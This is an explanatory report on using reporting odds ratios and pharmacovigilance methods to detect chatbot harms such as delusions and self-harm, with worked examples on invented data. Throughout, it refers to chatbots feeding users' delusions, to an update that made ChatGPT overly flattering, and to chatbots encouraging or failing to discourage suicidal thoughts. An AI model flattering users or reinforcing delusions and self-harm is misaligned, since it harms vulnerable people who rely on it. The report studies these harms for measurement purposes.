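Exposure cancels out, because *E*₁ and *E*₂ each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Many reporting habits cancel out too. If users of X are three times as likely to report anything, *r*₁ and *s*₁ both triple and the ROR stays the same. If people are half as likely to report a delusion as a billing problem, whichever chatbot they used, *r*₁ and *r*₂ fall by the same factor and the ROR stays the same.

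A reporting effect specific to one chatbot and one harm does not cancel in the ROR. For example, publicity about delusions in users of X could double *r*₁ without changing the other three probabilities, which would double the ROR.

Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, derived the same result for medicines. They cite estimates that sometimes only one reaction in 70 reaches the database, and show that under-reporting on this scale would not bias the ROR if it affected all four cells equally. They give hair loss as an example where under-reporting does bias the ROR. Patients and doctors rarely report it with chemotherapy, where they accept it as part of treatment, but they often report it with terbinafine, which many people take for unsightly toenails.

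For chatbots, the calculation also cancels differences in the amount of use but not in the kind of use. The use that could lead to a delusion may be mostly long personal conversations, while any use could lead to a billing dispute. If X's users hold more long personal conversations than its rivals' users do, *h*₁ is higher for that reason alone.

An analyst can calculate how strong a pair-specific reporting effect would have to be to explain a result. It would have to multiply reports of delusions with X by 3.08 to account for the whole of an ROR of 3.08, or by 1.85 to account for the lower confidence limit. Van der Heijden and colleagues reasoned this way about diclofenac, a painkiller with an ROR of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions, and thought reporting habits were unlikely to explain an ROR that large. Reporting habits could more easily explain an ROR of about 3, especially for a harm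 that has been widely covered in the news.

They also found a comparison that can cancel even the pair-specific effect. In Dutch reports, the odds ratio between diuretics and signs of heart failure was 1.29 among patients who did not take anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those who did. If heart failure was over-reported with diuretics, both figures would be too high. If both were inflated by the same factor, the ratio between them, 2.35, would be unaffected. An analyst of chatbot reports could likewise compare the ROR for delusions among people who used a memory feature with the ROR among people who did not. This would fail if the press coverage had been about the memory feature, because people who used it would then be especially likely to report.

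### Why RORs do not rank products by risk

Suppose X causes ten times as many delusions per user as its rivals, and ten times as many cases of every other harm. Then *h*₁/*h*₂ and *k*₁/*k*₂ are both 10, so the ROR is 1, the same as if X were no more harmful than its rivals.

A product can also have a high ROR for a harm that it causes less often than the comparison products do. Suppose everybody reports every harm, X has four million users and the comparison products have one million between them. The invented table would then mean that X causes 10 delusions per million users and the comparison products cause 30. The ROR would still be 3.08, because X's rate of other harms is even further below theirs. If X had half a million users instead, the same table would mean that it causes 80 delusions per million.

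The ROR can also rise without any new delusions. If half of X's 160 other reports were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and the company had fixed the problem before anyone complained, *b* would be 80 and the ROR would double to 6.17.

*Agent-Specific Clinical Profiles of Antibiotic-Associated Encephalopathy* (Itagaki, 2026) shows how much the figure for a real drug can vary. It examines reports of encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, in Japanese and American databases.

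| Antibiotic | ROR, Japan | ROR, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Metronidazole | 186.70 | 29.11 |
| Cefepime | 55.33 | 69.29 |

Metronidazole had the highest ROR in Japan, while cefepime had the highest in the United States. The ROR also depended on the case definition. When Itagaki counted only reports coded "encephalopathy" and left out those coded "toxic encephalopathy", metronidazole's ROR in Japan fell from 186.70 to 32.59. All five antibiotics in the study had an ROR clearly above 1 in both countries, so both databases showed disproportionate reporting, though the size differed. Itagaki declined to compare the antibiotics' risks on this basis.

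Specialists have disagreed about whether an ROR can ever estimate relative risk. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that it can, if the analyst treats the database as the source for a case-control study and chooses the control reports carefully. In the formula above, the ROR equals the relative risk, *h*₁/*h*₂, if the control harms occur at the same rate whichever product people use, so that *k*₁/*k*₂ is 1, and there is no pair-specific reporting effect. Fusaroli and colleagues reject interpreting the ROR as a relative risk in practice, even after careful adjustments.

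Suitable control harms are hard to think of for chatbots, because billing disputes depend on each company's subscription policy and bad advice depends on the model. The 2004 argument is more useful as a reason to examine what is in *b* and *d* than as a justification for reporting relative risks.

An ROR near 1 does not rule out harm from a product, either. Fusaroli and colleagues describe the asthma drug montelukast, which had 31 reports of photosensitivity (an abnormal reaction to sunlight), slightly fewer than the 37 expected. But reviewers had already identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports in eight countries. In four of those reports, the reaction resolved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of the four it came back when the patient restarted it.

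### Choosing the comparison products

The choice of comparison products can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the 400 comparison reports in the invented table came from companion apps and general assistants, and the analyst also has 100 reports about the previous version of X, which the main table left out.

| Comparator (invented data) | Delusions | Other harms | ROR for product X (95% interval) |
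|---|---|---|---|
| All other chatbots | 30 | 370 | 3.08 (1.85 to 5.13) |
| Companion apps | 20 | 80 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.82) |
| General assistants | 10 | 290 | 7.25 (3.53 to 14.9) |
| Previous version of X | 10 | 90 | 2.25 (1.07 to 4.71) |

All of these RORs are correct, but an ROR of 7.25 against general assistants might arise because X makes people deluded or because lonely and unwell people prefer X to general assistants. Drug analysts call the second possibility confounding by indication. In Fusaroli and colleagues' data, insulin had more reports of stroke than expected (167 against 114), but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, insulin had fewer reports of stroke than expected (81 against 166).

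Companion apps may attract people more like the users of X, but if those apps also cause delusions, comparing X with them will hide a real effect. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. Many of these drugs harm the heart, so a signal that a new one does may disappear when it is compared with the others. They recommend using the whole database first, then checking the result with narrower comparisons chosen in advance and for a stated reason.

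The natural comparison for a claim that an update did harm is with earlier versions of the same product. The brand and most of the users stay the same, which removes many of the differences that exist between products. However, reports seldom name the version, so the analyst usually has to infer it from the date. The comparison then also reflects anything else that changed between the two periods, including press coverage.

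Restricting the analysis to certain reports, rather than certain products, can hide a real harm. An analyst might want to keep only cases that led to a hospital admission, since these seem more reliable. Fusaroli and colleagues tried something similar with pembrolizumab, a cancer drug known to damage the heart. Across all reports, cardiac failure was more common than expected (359 reports, against 152 expected). Among serious reports alone, it was not (261, against 291 expected). Patients on pembrolizumab are frail, so doctors class many of their other reactions as serious too, which adds to the drug's total of serious reports. Restricting the reports could hide a chatbot's harm in the same way if the chatbot were popular with people who already have a severe mental illness, because its users would often enter hospital for other reasons.

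Splitting the reports by age or sex is usually safer and sometimes essential. Finasteride, which mostly men take, showed no clear excess of breast cancer reports in the whole database (59 reports against 47 expected), but it showed a large excess among men (47 against one expected). If an app's users were mainly teenagers, an analyst might need to compare their reports with those from teenagers who used other chatbots. This works only if the reports record age, and each split leaves fewer reports in each group.

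### Masking by a heavily reported product

A very large number of reports about one product and harm can hide the same harm in other products. Suppose chatbot Y has 20 reports of delusions and 80 of other harms, and a market leader with 400 and 1,600 is added to the comparison products. The comparison pool then contains 430 delusion reports and 1,970 others. Y's ROR is 1.15 with the market leader in the pool (interval 0.69 to 1.89) and 3.08 without it (interval 1.67 to 5.70). Delusions make up 20% of reports for both Y and the leader, so including the leader raises the pool's proportion close to Y's.

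Fusaroli and colleagues give a real example with the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in the database. With the statin reports included, venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, it stood out in 2003, with 14 reports against six expected. A single vaccination campaign can alter a whole database in this way. According to *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 campaign on disproportionality indicator* (2024), COVID-19 vaccines accounted for more than 10% of the reports in the World Health Organization's database by July 2022.

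ChatGPT is the chatbot most likely to mask others, so an analyst studying another chatbot should calculate the ROR with and without ChatGPT's reports and give both results.

A large number of unrelated reports has the opposite effect, which Fusaroli and colleagues call background dilution. If 1,000 people complained about a rival's price rise and the analyst counted these complaints in *d*, the ROR for X and delusions would rise from 3.08 to 11.4. Public complaint records contain many such complaints, so the analyst needs a rule for which ones count as harms before calculating the ROR.

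### Many comparisons and linked reports

An analyst who screens ten chatbots for 20 harms calculates 200 RORs. Even if no chatbot was associated with any harm, about 2.5% of the intervals would lie wholly above 1 by chance, giving roughly five false signals. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 200 comparisons, the interval for X and delusions widens to about 1.2 to 8.0, which is still wholly above 1.

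*Integrated pharmacovigilance assessment of drug-associated cholangitis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this correction when screening the FDA's database for drugs reported with inflammation of the bile ducts. Eighty-four drugs still met the study's criteria for a signal. The second strongest signal was for ursodeoxycholic acid (ROR 51.17), which doctors prescribe for bile duct disease. The correction removes false signals due to chance, but not those that arise because the patients were already ill. For the same reason, a chatbot marketed to people in distress would probably have a high ROR for distress.

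Large databases make such mistakes look precise. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes an early signal linking statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. An FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk.

Analysts also make more comparisons when they try several definitions of a delusion, several periods and several comparators, though a published table may contain only one of those comparisons. They can guard against this by choosing the main analysis in advance and publishing the alternatives beside it.

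The confidence interval also assumes that people reported independently. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with an expected 101. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. The likely source was a single court case. When reports listing all seven complaints were excluded, 67 remained, compared with an expected 97. If a law firm had submitted 20 of X's 40 delusion reports, excluding them would reduce the ROR to 1.54, with an interval of 0.85 to 2.80. Some or all of the 20 people may well have suffered delusions, but their reports are weak evidence that delusions are *disproportionately* common among reports about X, because the firm was looking for people who had them.

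### Why a collection of one harm is not enough

A support group for people with delusions, or a search for news stories about psychiatric crises, might supply *a* and *c* but little or nothing for *b* and *d*. The analyst would know that X had 40 delusion reports and its rivals had 30. By the formula above, the ratio of these counts is (*E*₁/*E*₂) × (*h*₁/*h*₂) × (*r*₁/*r*₂). None of these factors cancels, so X may have more reports because it has more users, more delusions per user or users who are more likely to report them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about raw counts of AI incidents from any source.

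An analyst cannot safely repair the table by taking *b* and *d* from another source, such as complaints to a consumer agency, because the ROR would then depend on how well each source reaches each product's users. If X's users had a large online forum that recommended the support group, and its rivals' users did not, X's delusion count would rise but its complaint count would not. Mixing the sources would thus create a pair-specific reporting effect.

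Some collections are restricted in other ways. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents that involved harm, or a credible risk of it, to people under 18. The collection includes several kinds of harm, so in principle it could be used to compare one kind with another among minors. It could not show that a product's incidents involve minors more often than its rivals' do, because it contains no incidents involving only adults. It also assigns each incident one primary type of failure, so if an incident involved both sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, coders had to pick one, which would lower the count for the other.

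Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission are better suited to the calculation because they cover several companies and many kinds of problem. But Gizmodo's set has no comparison row, because every complaint in it was about ChatGPT. Few of the complaints in FedScoop's set described delusions, and the counts for smaller companies would be very small.

Two short searches in December 2026, one of preprints and one of the wider web, found no published ROR analysis of chatbot reports. The 2026 classification framework includes a case study of conversational AI and self-harm. It concludes that the public data, though imperfect, allow meaningful analysis, but it classifies the evidence instead of calculating an ROR.

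*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) gives the closest formal method for AI, which compares a group's share of reports with its share of the population. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most *b* times the average, then its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

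The same reasoning would work for a chatbot if the analyst treated its users as the group. Product X accounted for 40 of the 70 delusion reports in the invented data, or 57%. If it accounted for 30% of use, β would be 1.9. Assuming again that the group was at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a delusion, its risk would be at least 1.5 times the average, before allowing for chance. Unlike the ROR, this is an estimate of risk. But the analyst would have to justify the limit of 1.25 and obtain X's share of use, which companies seldom publish in a suitable form. If publicity had made users of X twice as likely as the average user to report a delusion, the lower limit on their relative risk would fall to 0.95, and the reports would no longer show any excess risk.

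## Checking whether publicity or growing use explains the reports

In the invented data, product X had an ROR of 3.08 for delusions, which passed the usual statistical tests but could still be due to news coverage. If publicity had tripled the delusion reports about X and left all other reports unchanged, the ROR without publicity would have been about 1.03, and X would have looked no different from its rivals. An analyst therefore has to judge whether publicity could have had an effect that large. A rise in reports over time may also be due to more people using the product.

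### How much publicity changes reporting

Notoriety bias is the distortion that arises when publicity about a product and a harm makes people more likely to report that pair. Stimulated reporting is any rise in reports prompted by an outside event, such as a regulator's warning, a television programme, a lawsuit or a support group's campaign. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the two terms as nearly the same, but the difference matters for the ROR. If a television programme leads X's users to report every kind of harm twice as often, reporting has been stimulated but the ROR stays the same.

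French researchers measured the effect by calculating RORs in their national drug database before and after four safety alerts.

| Drug and harm | Reports before | Reports after | ROR before | ROR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pergolide, heart valve disease | 0 | 63 | – | 9,400 |
| Infliximab, tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 | 430 |
| Atypical antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Statins, rhabdomyolysis | 25 | 63 | 5.8 | 9.4 |

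The statin alert followed the withdrawal of one drug, cerivastatin, and the table leaves out reports about that drug. Publicity about cerivastatin therefore seems to have increased reports about other statins, which drug analysts call a ripple effect. The ROR for infliximab fell, but it was based on so few reports that the change could easily be due to chance.

Reports can jump after an alert and still be correct. Pergolide, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, does damage heart valves. Five of the 63 cases had occurred before the alert, when presumably nobody suspected the drug.

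Larger studies have mostly found little effect on average. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared the number of reports in the six months before and after FDA alerts for 43 drugs, then did the same around a "sham alert", an imaginary alert dated 15 months before the real one. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. The abstract gives these as counts out of 100 drugs, but only 43 of the 100 had a sham alert.

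When Hoffman and colleagues counted only reports of the harm named in the alert, over a full year, the median change was a 5% fall after real alerts and a 59% rise after sham ones. This difference probably reflects the timing of the sham alerts more than any effect of publicity, because the year after a sham alert was the year leading up to the real one, when reports may have been accumulating and prompting the FDA to act. The study also required at least five reports of the named harm in the quarter before the alert, so a drug like pergolide, which had none, could not have qualified. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analyses FDA reports and had an interest in the data being usable.

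*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* found that the reporting odds ratio (ROR) rose after an alert for 14 of 31 drugs and fell for 17. Its conclusion that the database has no notoriety bias goes too far, because an average change near zero can include a few very large effects. A separate comparison of 16 FDA safety communications found that the odds of a report naming the harm rose by a factor of between 3.9 and 40.6 after four of them, and did not change significantly after seven. Some of the largest increases involved drugs that were also the subject of many legal claims.

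These studies looked at regulators' notices, which many patients never see. Television can have a much larger effect. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found about six adverse reaction reports a month before any coverage, 26 a month after newspaper stories, and 79 a month while the main television news was covering the change. The authorities maintained that the old and new tablets were pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people develop or notice symptoms because they expect them, though some patients may already have had the symptoms and blamed the tablets only after the coverage.

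The bulletins featured patients describing what had happened to them. Much of the coverage of chatbot delusions also features first-hand accounts, so an analyst should not assume that its effect is as small as an average FDA alert's.

### The Weber effect

Reports about a new drug may peak and then decline as the novelty wears off, even if the drug's safety doesn't change. Cutroneo and colleagues put the peak of this pattern, called the Weber effect, in the first 18 months after approval. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) looked for it in 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports increased for three quarters and then stayed fairly steady for the next 13, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*. *Diverging Safety Signals* found a peak at the end of the second year for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy,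 an inherited disease that weakens the muscles.

A new chatbot model might attract a similar burst of attention within weeks. It would then be fairer to compare its first month with an older model's first month than with the older model's tenth. This extra attention would cancel out of the ROR if people reported everything about the new model more often, but not if they were mainly looking for flattery or delusions because the previous model was notorious for them.

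### Splitting the reports by date

Researchers usually check for notoriety bias by calculating the ROR before and after the publicity began. Suppose the first major news story about X and delusions appeared partway through the period covered by the invented data.

| Invented data | X: delusions | X: other harms | Rivals: delusions | Rivals: other harms | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
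| Before coverage | 6 | 74 | 12 | 148 | 1.00 (0.36 to 2.77) |
| After coverage | 34 | 86 | 18 | 222 | 4.88 (2.61 to 9.09) |
| Whole period | 40 | 160 | 30 | 370 | 3.08 (1.85 to 5.13) |

Before the press coverage, delusions made up 7.5% of reports about X and the same share of reports about its rivals. Afterwards, the share rose to 28% for X and stayed at 7.5% for the rivals. The coverage may have created the signal, but these figures alone don't prove it.

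But the table would look the same if, shortly before the story, the company had released an update that made X about five times as likely to feed a delusion. Multiplying the harm rate by five has the same effect on the number of reports as multiplying the reporting probability by five. A harmful update and a rise in publicity are also likely to happen at about the same time, because journalists hear from the people the update has harmed. For example, the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT overly flattering quickly became a public controversy.

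The earlier ROR of 1.00 is weak evidence that X used to be harmless, because it is based on six delusion reports and its interval extends to 2.77. The later ROR is 4.88 times the earlier one, with an interval from about 1.5 to 16. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The split does show that publicity would have had to multiply delusion reports about X by almost five to explain the whole of the later ROR. If publicity tripled those reports, and only after the coverage began, removing its effect would reduce the later ROR to 1.63, with an interval from 0.87 to 3.03. That would no longer count as a signal, but a real effect would still be possible.

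Publicity adds reports, so it helps a product and event reach any minimum number of reports that analysts require. Some analysts still use a minimum to deal with publicity. For example, Silva, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, state that they mitigated notoriety bias by requiring at least three reports of each vaccine and event. Reports of pergolide and heart valve disease would have fallen short of this minimum before the alert and easily exceeded it afterwards. In the invented data, the report counts exceed the minimum in both periods.

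### When the harm began

Dates of onset can sometimes separate a harmful update from publicity. Suppose X's update came out on 1 March and the first story appeared on 1 May. The analyst could sort the 34 later delusion reports by when each delusion began. Here are two invented results:

| When the delusion began | If the update was responsible | If publicity was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| In the year before 1 March | 3 | 14 |
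| March or April | 17 | 4 |
| From 1 May onwards | 6 | 8 |
| Not stated | 8 | 8 |

In the middle column, half the delusions began in the two months when people were using the updated model but had not yet read about the problem. In the right-hand column, most of the dated delusions that began before the coverage also began before the update, so the coverage apparently prompted people to report old cases. Those people may have suffered real harm, and X may have contributed, but the update did not cause it.

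The analyst should sort the reports in the other three cells of the two-by-two table the same way and calculate an ROR for each onset period. Otherwise, a cluster in March and April might only reflect a general increase in use.

Many reports do not include the date a delusion began, and people who can give that date may differ from those who cannot. Someone who has read that a March update caused delusions may also misremember their own as beginning in March. Timestamps in a transcript are better evidence, if the user or a relative can still access the account.

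Reporting delays can also hide recent harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days between event and report for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. If reports of chatbot harm were delayed as long, an analyst working in July would see few reports of delusions that began in June, and might wrongly conclude that the harm had stopped.

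### Negative controls

A negative control is a harm or product that the suspected cause should not affect. If the control also changes, another cause is probably involved. MacKrill and colleagues compared three symptoms that the television bulletins mentioned with three that the bulletins did not mention.

| Symptom | Did the bulletins mention it? | Reports a month before coverage | Reports a month after television coverage |
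|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.40 | 24.00 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.20 | 8.33 |
| "Brain zaps" | Yes | 0 | 7.00 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.20 | 7.00 |
| Irritability | No | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | No | 0.40 | 4.25 |

Suicidal thoughts increased by far the most, which suggests that viewers reported what they had heard about. However, the control symptoms clearly increased too, and dizziness became as common as brain zaps. The multiples are unreliable, because 0.20 reports a month is only one report in five months. Each report listed nearly three side effects on average, so a patient who wrote in about suicidal thoughts may well have added dizziness. An analyst who assumed that publicity could affect only the symptoms mentioned on television would have mistaken the rise in dizziness for a fault in the new tablets.

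Using billing disputes as a control for reports of chatbot delusions reveals little about notoriety bias. If publicity makes X's users complain more about everything, billing disputes will increase, but the ROR already cancels out that effect. If billing disputes do not increase, publicity may still have affected only delusion reports.

A better control would be a group exposed to the same publicity but not to the suspected cause. Suppose some of X's customers stayed on the old model after the update. They would also see stories about X and delusions, so the update would be an unlikely explanation if their delusion reports increased as much as everyone else's, and a more plausible one if their reports did not increase. The comparison would fail if these customers were mostly businesses that used X for spreadsheets, because they would have few conversations in which a delusion could develop.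 It would also fail if the reports did not identify the model, which they usually don't.

### Comparators with the same publicity

A comparison product can reveal or remove the effect of publicity only if it received similar publicity. *The role of media and the Internet on vaccine adverse event reporting* (2014) compared American reports about Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, with reports about the meningitis vaccine Menactra. Both were new vaccines for adolescents, but Gardasil had more press coverage, more internet searches and more reports. Newspaper coverage of Gardasil rose sharply in February 2007 and then declined, while searches remained steady and predicted the continuing rise in reports. An ROR comparing the two vaccines could therefore reflect differences in publicity long after newspaper coverage had declined.

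In the invented data, delusion reports about X's rivals rose by half, from 12 to 18, and reports of other harms from those rivals also rose by half. A general scare about chatbots and delusions would probably have raised the rivals' delusion reports by more than that. Publicity can therefore explain the delusion reports about X only if the coverage was mainly about X, which an analyst can check by reading the stories.

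Even products with the same publicity can be hard to compare. In 2003, a British television programme and a series of warnings linked suicide to selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a class of antidepressants. *Effect of Date of Drug Marketing on Disproportionality Measures in Pharmacovigilance* (Pariente, Daveluy and colleagues, 2009) found that in the following months the newest of these drugs, escitalopram, had a much higher proportion of suicide reports than the others. The older drugs had years of reports from before the publicity, which lowered their overall proportions, whereas most of escitalopram's reports came afterwards.

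The same could happen with two equally harmful chatbots. Suppose that 5% of reports about each chatbot mention delusions before a scare and 20% do after it. The older chatbot has 400 reports from before the scare and 100 from after it, so 40 of its 500 reports mention delusions. The newer one has 100 reports, all from after the scare, and 20 of them mention delusions. The newer chatbot's ROR against the older one is 2.9, even though the share of reports mentioning delusions is the same for both in each period. Using only reports from after the scare gives the correct ROR of 1.

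Publicity about one chatbot can also hide a real difference between it and others. If coverage of ChatGPT led users of other chatbots to report their own delusions, ChatGPT's ROR against those chatbots would be too low. The withdrawal of cerivastatin apparently led to more reports about other statins in the same way.

### Who sent the reports

Publicity affects some kinds of reporter more than others, so it can help to calculate the ROR separately for users, relatives, clinicians and lawyers. Tippett and Chen (2020), in *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?*, analysed 412,901 FDA reports about 28 groups of drugs featured in American law firms' television advertisements. Lawyers submitted 6% of the reports overall. Their share was 0.6% for the median drug group but 68% for testosterone. The lawyers' testosterone reports arrived in bursts months after the advertising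 had peaked, perhaps because firms submitted them in batches.

Two FDA officials wrote that reports associated with litigation can affect signal detection (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). An analyst can remove lawyers' reports and see whether a signal survives. That works well for a drug like testosterone, but it does not remove lawyers' influence on what other people report. For example, a client might see an advertisement and file a complaint personally, and the database would list them as a consumer.

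Analysing clinicians' reports separately from the public's would in principle be more informative, because a psychiatrist who has examined a patient needs less prompting to recognise a delusion. But clinicians also read the news, and public collections of chatbot complaints contain few of their reports. If a signal disappeared when the analyst removed reports from users and relatives, that might only be because hardly any reports remained.

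### Measuring the publicity itself

Another approach is to include counts of news stories or internet searches, called media covariates, in a statistical model of the reports. Tippett and Chen used the previous week's advertising, searches, news coverage and FDA actions to predict each drug's weekly reports. An FDA action predicted about 19% more reports and news coverage about 9% more. Ten extra points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest predicted about 7% more. The amount of advertising had no significant effect, even on reports from lawyers. All four measures together explained only about 4% of the variation in weekly reports.

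In *Bad news*, Faasse, Porsius and colleagues (2017) studied reports about Gardasil in New Zealand over seven and a half years. After adjusting for the year and the number of vaccinations, they found that news coverage in one month predicted more reports in the next. Internet searches in the same month as the reports accounted for part of this effect. They suggest that the publicity, rather than the vaccine, caused some of the events.

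Adjusting for news stories and online searches can remove a real effect as easily as a false one. If an update harms a thousand people, some of them will contact journalists and others will search online for an explanation. The update then causes the stories and searches as well as the reports, so adjusting for them may make the extra reports look like a result of publicity. Using only stories published before the reports only partly solves this, because a first wave of harmed users may prompt stories just before a second wave reports.

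Searches for "ChatGPT" partly measure exposure, because most people who search for the name want to use the chatbot. Searches for "AI psychosis" are a better measure of publicity about delusions, but they do not show which chatbot people had in mind.

An analyst could also look for a natural experiment, such as two countries that received the same update on the same day, but where a news story appeared months earlier in one than in the other. If reports rose in both countries when the update arrived, publicity in the first country would be a poor explanation, unless social media had already spread the story to the second.

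### Testing media records against mandatory filings

All these checks assume that the reports contain some usable information about the underlying harm. Abraham and colleagues tested how much information news reports contain, using reports about autonomous vehicles in California. Companies that test these vehicles on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. The collision reports do not depend on journalists' interest.

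Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with incidents that the AI Incident Database had drawn from the news. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month, while companies filed up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

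They also used rules to place each month in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the news data and then from the filings. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.06. They separately looked for dates when the level of each series shifted, and found five in the filings and three in the news data. Only two matched. The shifts in the filings in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 did not appear in the news data.

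The result is a strong warning against inferring trends from news reports, though the comparison was stricter than necessary. The news data had no incidents in 46 months, which the rules classified as "no evidenced occurrence". The filings included at least one collision every month, so the classifications could not agree in those 46. They agreed in about 13 of the remaining 39. (The paper's total is 85 months, but the dates it gives span only 74.) The two series also covered different events, since the filings included minor bumps and the news data were not limited to California. Some disagreement would therefore have occurred even if journalists had reported every serious crash.

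The raw count of news incidents was flat, but the number of incidents per mile driven appeared to decline. Abraham and colleagues take this as evidence that growing deployment kept the count from falling and that the vehicles did not become more dangerous. The decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with an unchanged rate.

They recommend having experts interpret such data in context, and show how someone who knew the industry could identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded. Their example assumes that a profit-seeking company would avoid making its cars more dangerous. Analysts of chatbot updates cannot assume the same, because they are often trying to find out whether an update made the chatbot more dangerous. There are also no mandatory filings for chatbots, like California's, to check the news against.

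### Allowing for growth in use

Growing use can explain a rise in the number of reports more easily than a rise in the ROR. Delusion reports about X increased from 6 to 34, a factor of 5.7. If the two periods were equally long and relevant use tripled between them, growth would explain a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 1.9 for changes in the harm rate and in reporting. Growth would not explain the rise in the ROR from 1.00 to 4.88 unless the kinds of use also changed, because exposure otherwise cancels out of the ROR.

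The analyst has to choose a measure of exposure that matches the harm. Suppose the number of users doubles, the number of long personal conversations quadruples, and the number of people who develop delusions also quadruples. The rate of delusions per user has doubled, but the rate per long conversation has not changed. The rate per user is more relevant to the burden on the public, while the rate per long conversation is more relevant to whether the model became more dangerous.

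When analysts can't measure exposure directly, they use proxies, some of them only loosely related to it. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the "stars" that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. A star is like a bookmark, so it indicates interest in a tool but not how many fake videos people made with it.

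Surveys can give a more direct estimate of chatbot use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites one from December 2025 in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. Another found that 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. But questions about health in general would not show whether conversations about suicide had also doubled.

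### The self-harm estimate for 2024 and 2025

The same framework includes the most detailed public attempt to estimate exposure and harm together for chatbots and self-harm. It defines exposure as conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. No company publishes either number for the whole market, so the estimate combines several sources:

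1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
2. **Other chatbots.** ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up its American users accordingly gives about 34 million weekly users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
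3. **Relevant conversations.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every chatbot and every week gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. **Harmful conversations.** OpenAI also published the share of undesired replies that its models gave in tests with difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimate multiplies the number of relevant conversations by this share.

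The third step passes a rough check. Four million conversations a year, at a weekly rate of 0.15% of users, implies an average of about 51 million users, which is plausible for a year that began with 34 million.

The estimate uses an undesired share of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, following changes in ChatGPT's default model. The table shows how these assumptions produce the annual totals. Dividing 2025 into three periods assumes that the number of users grew steadily through the year.

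| Period | Relevant conversations (millions) | Assumed harmful share | Harmful conversations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | **4.0** | **60%** | **2.4** |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 4.3 | 8% | 0.3 |
| **2025** | **12.0** | **33%** | **4.0** |

Harmful conversations increased by a factor of 1.7 and relevant conversations by a factor of 3, so the rate of harm fell to a little over half its previous level. The paper writes this ratio upside down, as 3/1.7. It classifies the trend as "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

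The fall from 60% to 33% comes from the estimate's assumptions, not from a finding about real conversations. The estimate assumed 60% for 2024, and the 33% for 2025 is the average of the three assumed shares, weighted by use. If the estimate had kept the share at 60% throughout, it would have given a figure of 7.2 million harmful conversations in 2025 and no change in the rate.

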